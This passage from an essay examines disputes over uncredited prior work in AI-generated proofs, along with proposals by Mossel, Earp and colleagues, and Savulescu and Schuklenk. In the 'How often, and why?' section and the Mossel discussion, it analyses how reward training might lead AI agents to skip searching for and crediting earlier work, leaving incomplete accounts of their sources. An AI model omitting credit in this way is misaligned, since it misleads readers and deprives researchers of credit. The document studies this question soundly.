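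Douglas and colleagues reported two faults in their statement of 25 November. The first was that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The second was that the earlier work on which the construction rests is "not properly credited".

The second finding carries more weight than a complaint from a rival or from an author who feels overlooked, because the reviewers had studied the proof closely and accepted it as correct, and OpenAI had approached them. But in that statement they did not name the neglected work or say how the omission happened. Their finding is about the credit in the submission and is not a finding of plagiarism or misuse of data.

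After the episode, the committee thought reviewers should hold such material for a short, fixed period so that they could publish it with an account of what it establishes. But it also thought physicists should agree on any such policy in an open discussion, which has not yet happened. It therefore released all the remaining material it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed, along with the problems it already knew of. It is still reviewing whether the material is correct and attributes work fairly, and plans to recruit more experts to help.

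### How often, and why?

These disputes show that experts can agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about where it came from. Two of the ten August results drew complaints, but that does not support an estimate that AI systems borrow 20% of the time. Miller stopped looking after the second page because he had seen enough, and specialists may not have examined the other papers as closely. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw a sample first and then search for a source for each item, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did with research proposals. They would also need a comparison sample of papers by people, who also overlook earlier work.

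The cases provide even less evidence about whether training by reward caused the missing citations, but a simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if Lean accepts its proof and nothing otherwise. It has time for 100 attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of success, so it succeeds about 63.4% of the time. If searching properly for earlier work to credit takes the time of ten attempts, the success rate falls to 59.5%. Training would then favour skipping the search, even though citing carries no penalty.

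The example leaves out that reading the literature also helps to solve problems. An agent might well learn to search thoroughly for useful ideas without learning to credit their sources, because Lean accepts the proof either way. But the omissions could equally come from the models' training text, the agents' instructions or the people who prepared the papers. To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of a model, one rewarded for correctness alone and one also rewarded for accurate credit, and compare which citations each leaves out.

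### Mossel's demand for records

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) contrasts two accounts of how a language model produces science that looks new. Either it reasons its way to the result, or it retrieves other people's work and presents it without credit, which is plagiarism. The same lemma could be evidence for either account, depending on whether somebody can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks that outsiders cannot settle such questions because companies keep the necessary records closed.

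Mossel then applies the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it. To refute the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result, a critic would have to show that the result was in the model's training data or that the user supplied the crucial idea in a prompt. A critic without the data or the prompts can do neither. Repeating the experiment may not help, because companies keep updating their models, and it can be expensive. According to Live Science, OpenAI's representatives estimated that an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer $15 million.

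Mossel therefore proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should publish four things:

1. the code used to train the model;
2. the full training data, in searchable form;
3. the model itself, including its internal settings;
4. the complete record of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

He thinks the training data is the most important and the record of prompts is the easiest to control, since researchers can run their own experiments. No major commercial model comes with its training data, though IBM has released the data, training procedure and model for its Granite family.

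The argument is strongest for Navier–Stokes, where the possible source was unpublished and only OpenAI could search its usage data. It is too strong as a general claim. Miller needed only a published paper, not OpenAI's records, to refute the claim that one step was new. But he could not test whether the model had used that paper.

The four items might not settle that either. As in the experiments on tracing, a match in the training data would not prove that the model had used the passage, and a search could miss a reworded or translated source, as Mossel acknowledges. The record of prompts and responses can also be too long to read in full. The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours.

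Mossel's two accounts also don't easily account for a new proof built from existing results. The problems in these disputes were open, so the model can't have found the finished theorem in a published paper, and the arguments are about the steps of the proof. Mathematicians routinely build new theorems from other people's lemmas, and nobody calls it plagiarism if the lemmas are cited. Fournier-Facio's complaint was compatible with the model having done something new by combining existing results.

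Even so, Mossel describes how false claims of novelty can arise without anybody lying. A model usually doesn't claim a discovery. It reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user then declares the result new. He suggests testing whether models do worse on recently derived knowledge than on older knowledge, which would be a sign of retrieval. He also asks whether recalling an idea might take much less computation than recalling it together with its source. If it does, systems would omit credit by default unless developers specifically trained them to provide it.

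### Borrowing without knowing it

Ethicists use the term "provenance problem" for cases in which someone's work goes uncredited although nobody intended to take it. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary case in which a researcher asks a language model to help with a paragraph. The result closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by a scholar called Smith. The researcher has never heard of Smith, and the model does not mention her.

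Earp and colleagues separate two wrongs that plagiarism usually combines. The researcher gets credit for Smith's idea, and Smith gets none. If the researcher discloses the use of AI and publishes every prompt, readers can see what the researcher contributed, which deals with the first wrong. The second remains because the disclosure doesn't mention Smith. OpenAI disclosed that a machine had written the August proofs, but Miller's paper still went uncited.

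Missing credit also harms other researchers. If someone found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and someone else repaired it in 1981, a reader who doesn't know the argument is Smith's will not find either paper. Lean would catch an outright error in a mathematical proof, but it would not lead the reader to later improvements or a simpler method.

The seriousness of the wrong depends on whether Smith's paper influenced the model at all. A model has probably absorbed a very famous text, but an obscure paper may have had almost no effect. The model might have produced the same paragraph even if Smith had never written hers, in which case the resemblance is a coincidence. Influence through training is harder to trace than influence through a search tool, which can leave a record. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so a log of what they opened could reveal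 some published sources.

Earp and colleagues suggest that authors who use AI should search for close precedents before they publish. Such a search would probably have been enough for the sphere-packing result, since Miller easily found his own paper, but it could not have found drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had never published.

### Is plagiarism an obsolete concept?

In *Forget Plagiarism*, an editorial in *Bioethics*, Julian Savulescu and Udo Schuklenk would give up the concept of plagiarism in regulation. They accept that stealing ideas is wrong but call plagiarism "functionally obsolete" because institutions can no longer police it. A plagiarist can have a language model reword stolen text until detection software fails to flag it, and the accuser also has to prove intent.

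The experiment they cite supports less than this. It showed that repeated paraphrasing can stop software from recognising text as AI-generated, but finding the source of an idea is a different task. Software that can't recognise AI-generated text may still be good at finding sources, and the systems in the PAN competition found the sources of many thoroughly reworded papers. Miller and Fournier-Facio identified sources because they knew their fields, and didn't need to recognise AI-written prose.

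Savulescu and Schuklenk would have institutions assess three things instead of plagiarism: how original the aims and the product are, what the human author contributed, and how useful the resulting knowledge is. They think that usefulness plausibly matters most, and that from the standpoint of knowledge it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced it. The proof about non-sofic groups did very well on usefulness. MathWorld, an online reference, credits OpenAI with the first example of such a group and lists later work by Kun and Thom, who strengthened part of the argument, and by Fournier-Facio, who constructed another.

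One advantage of their proposal for AI-written work is that an overseer who asks what is new in a proof doesn't have to decide whether a machine intended to deceive. But the overseer still has to know what existed before, so judging originality requires the same search as detecting plagiarism. Savulescu and Schuklenk would ask authors for detailed statements of originality and contribution, and they admit that authors can lie in these. An author could also make a false statement in good faith after relying on a model's search that missed a precedent.

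Usefulness also depends on credit in the longer run. Tufekci asked why mathematicians would present early work at conferences if an AI company could use it to finish first. If they keep early work to themselves, people and AI systems will have fewer ideas to build on.
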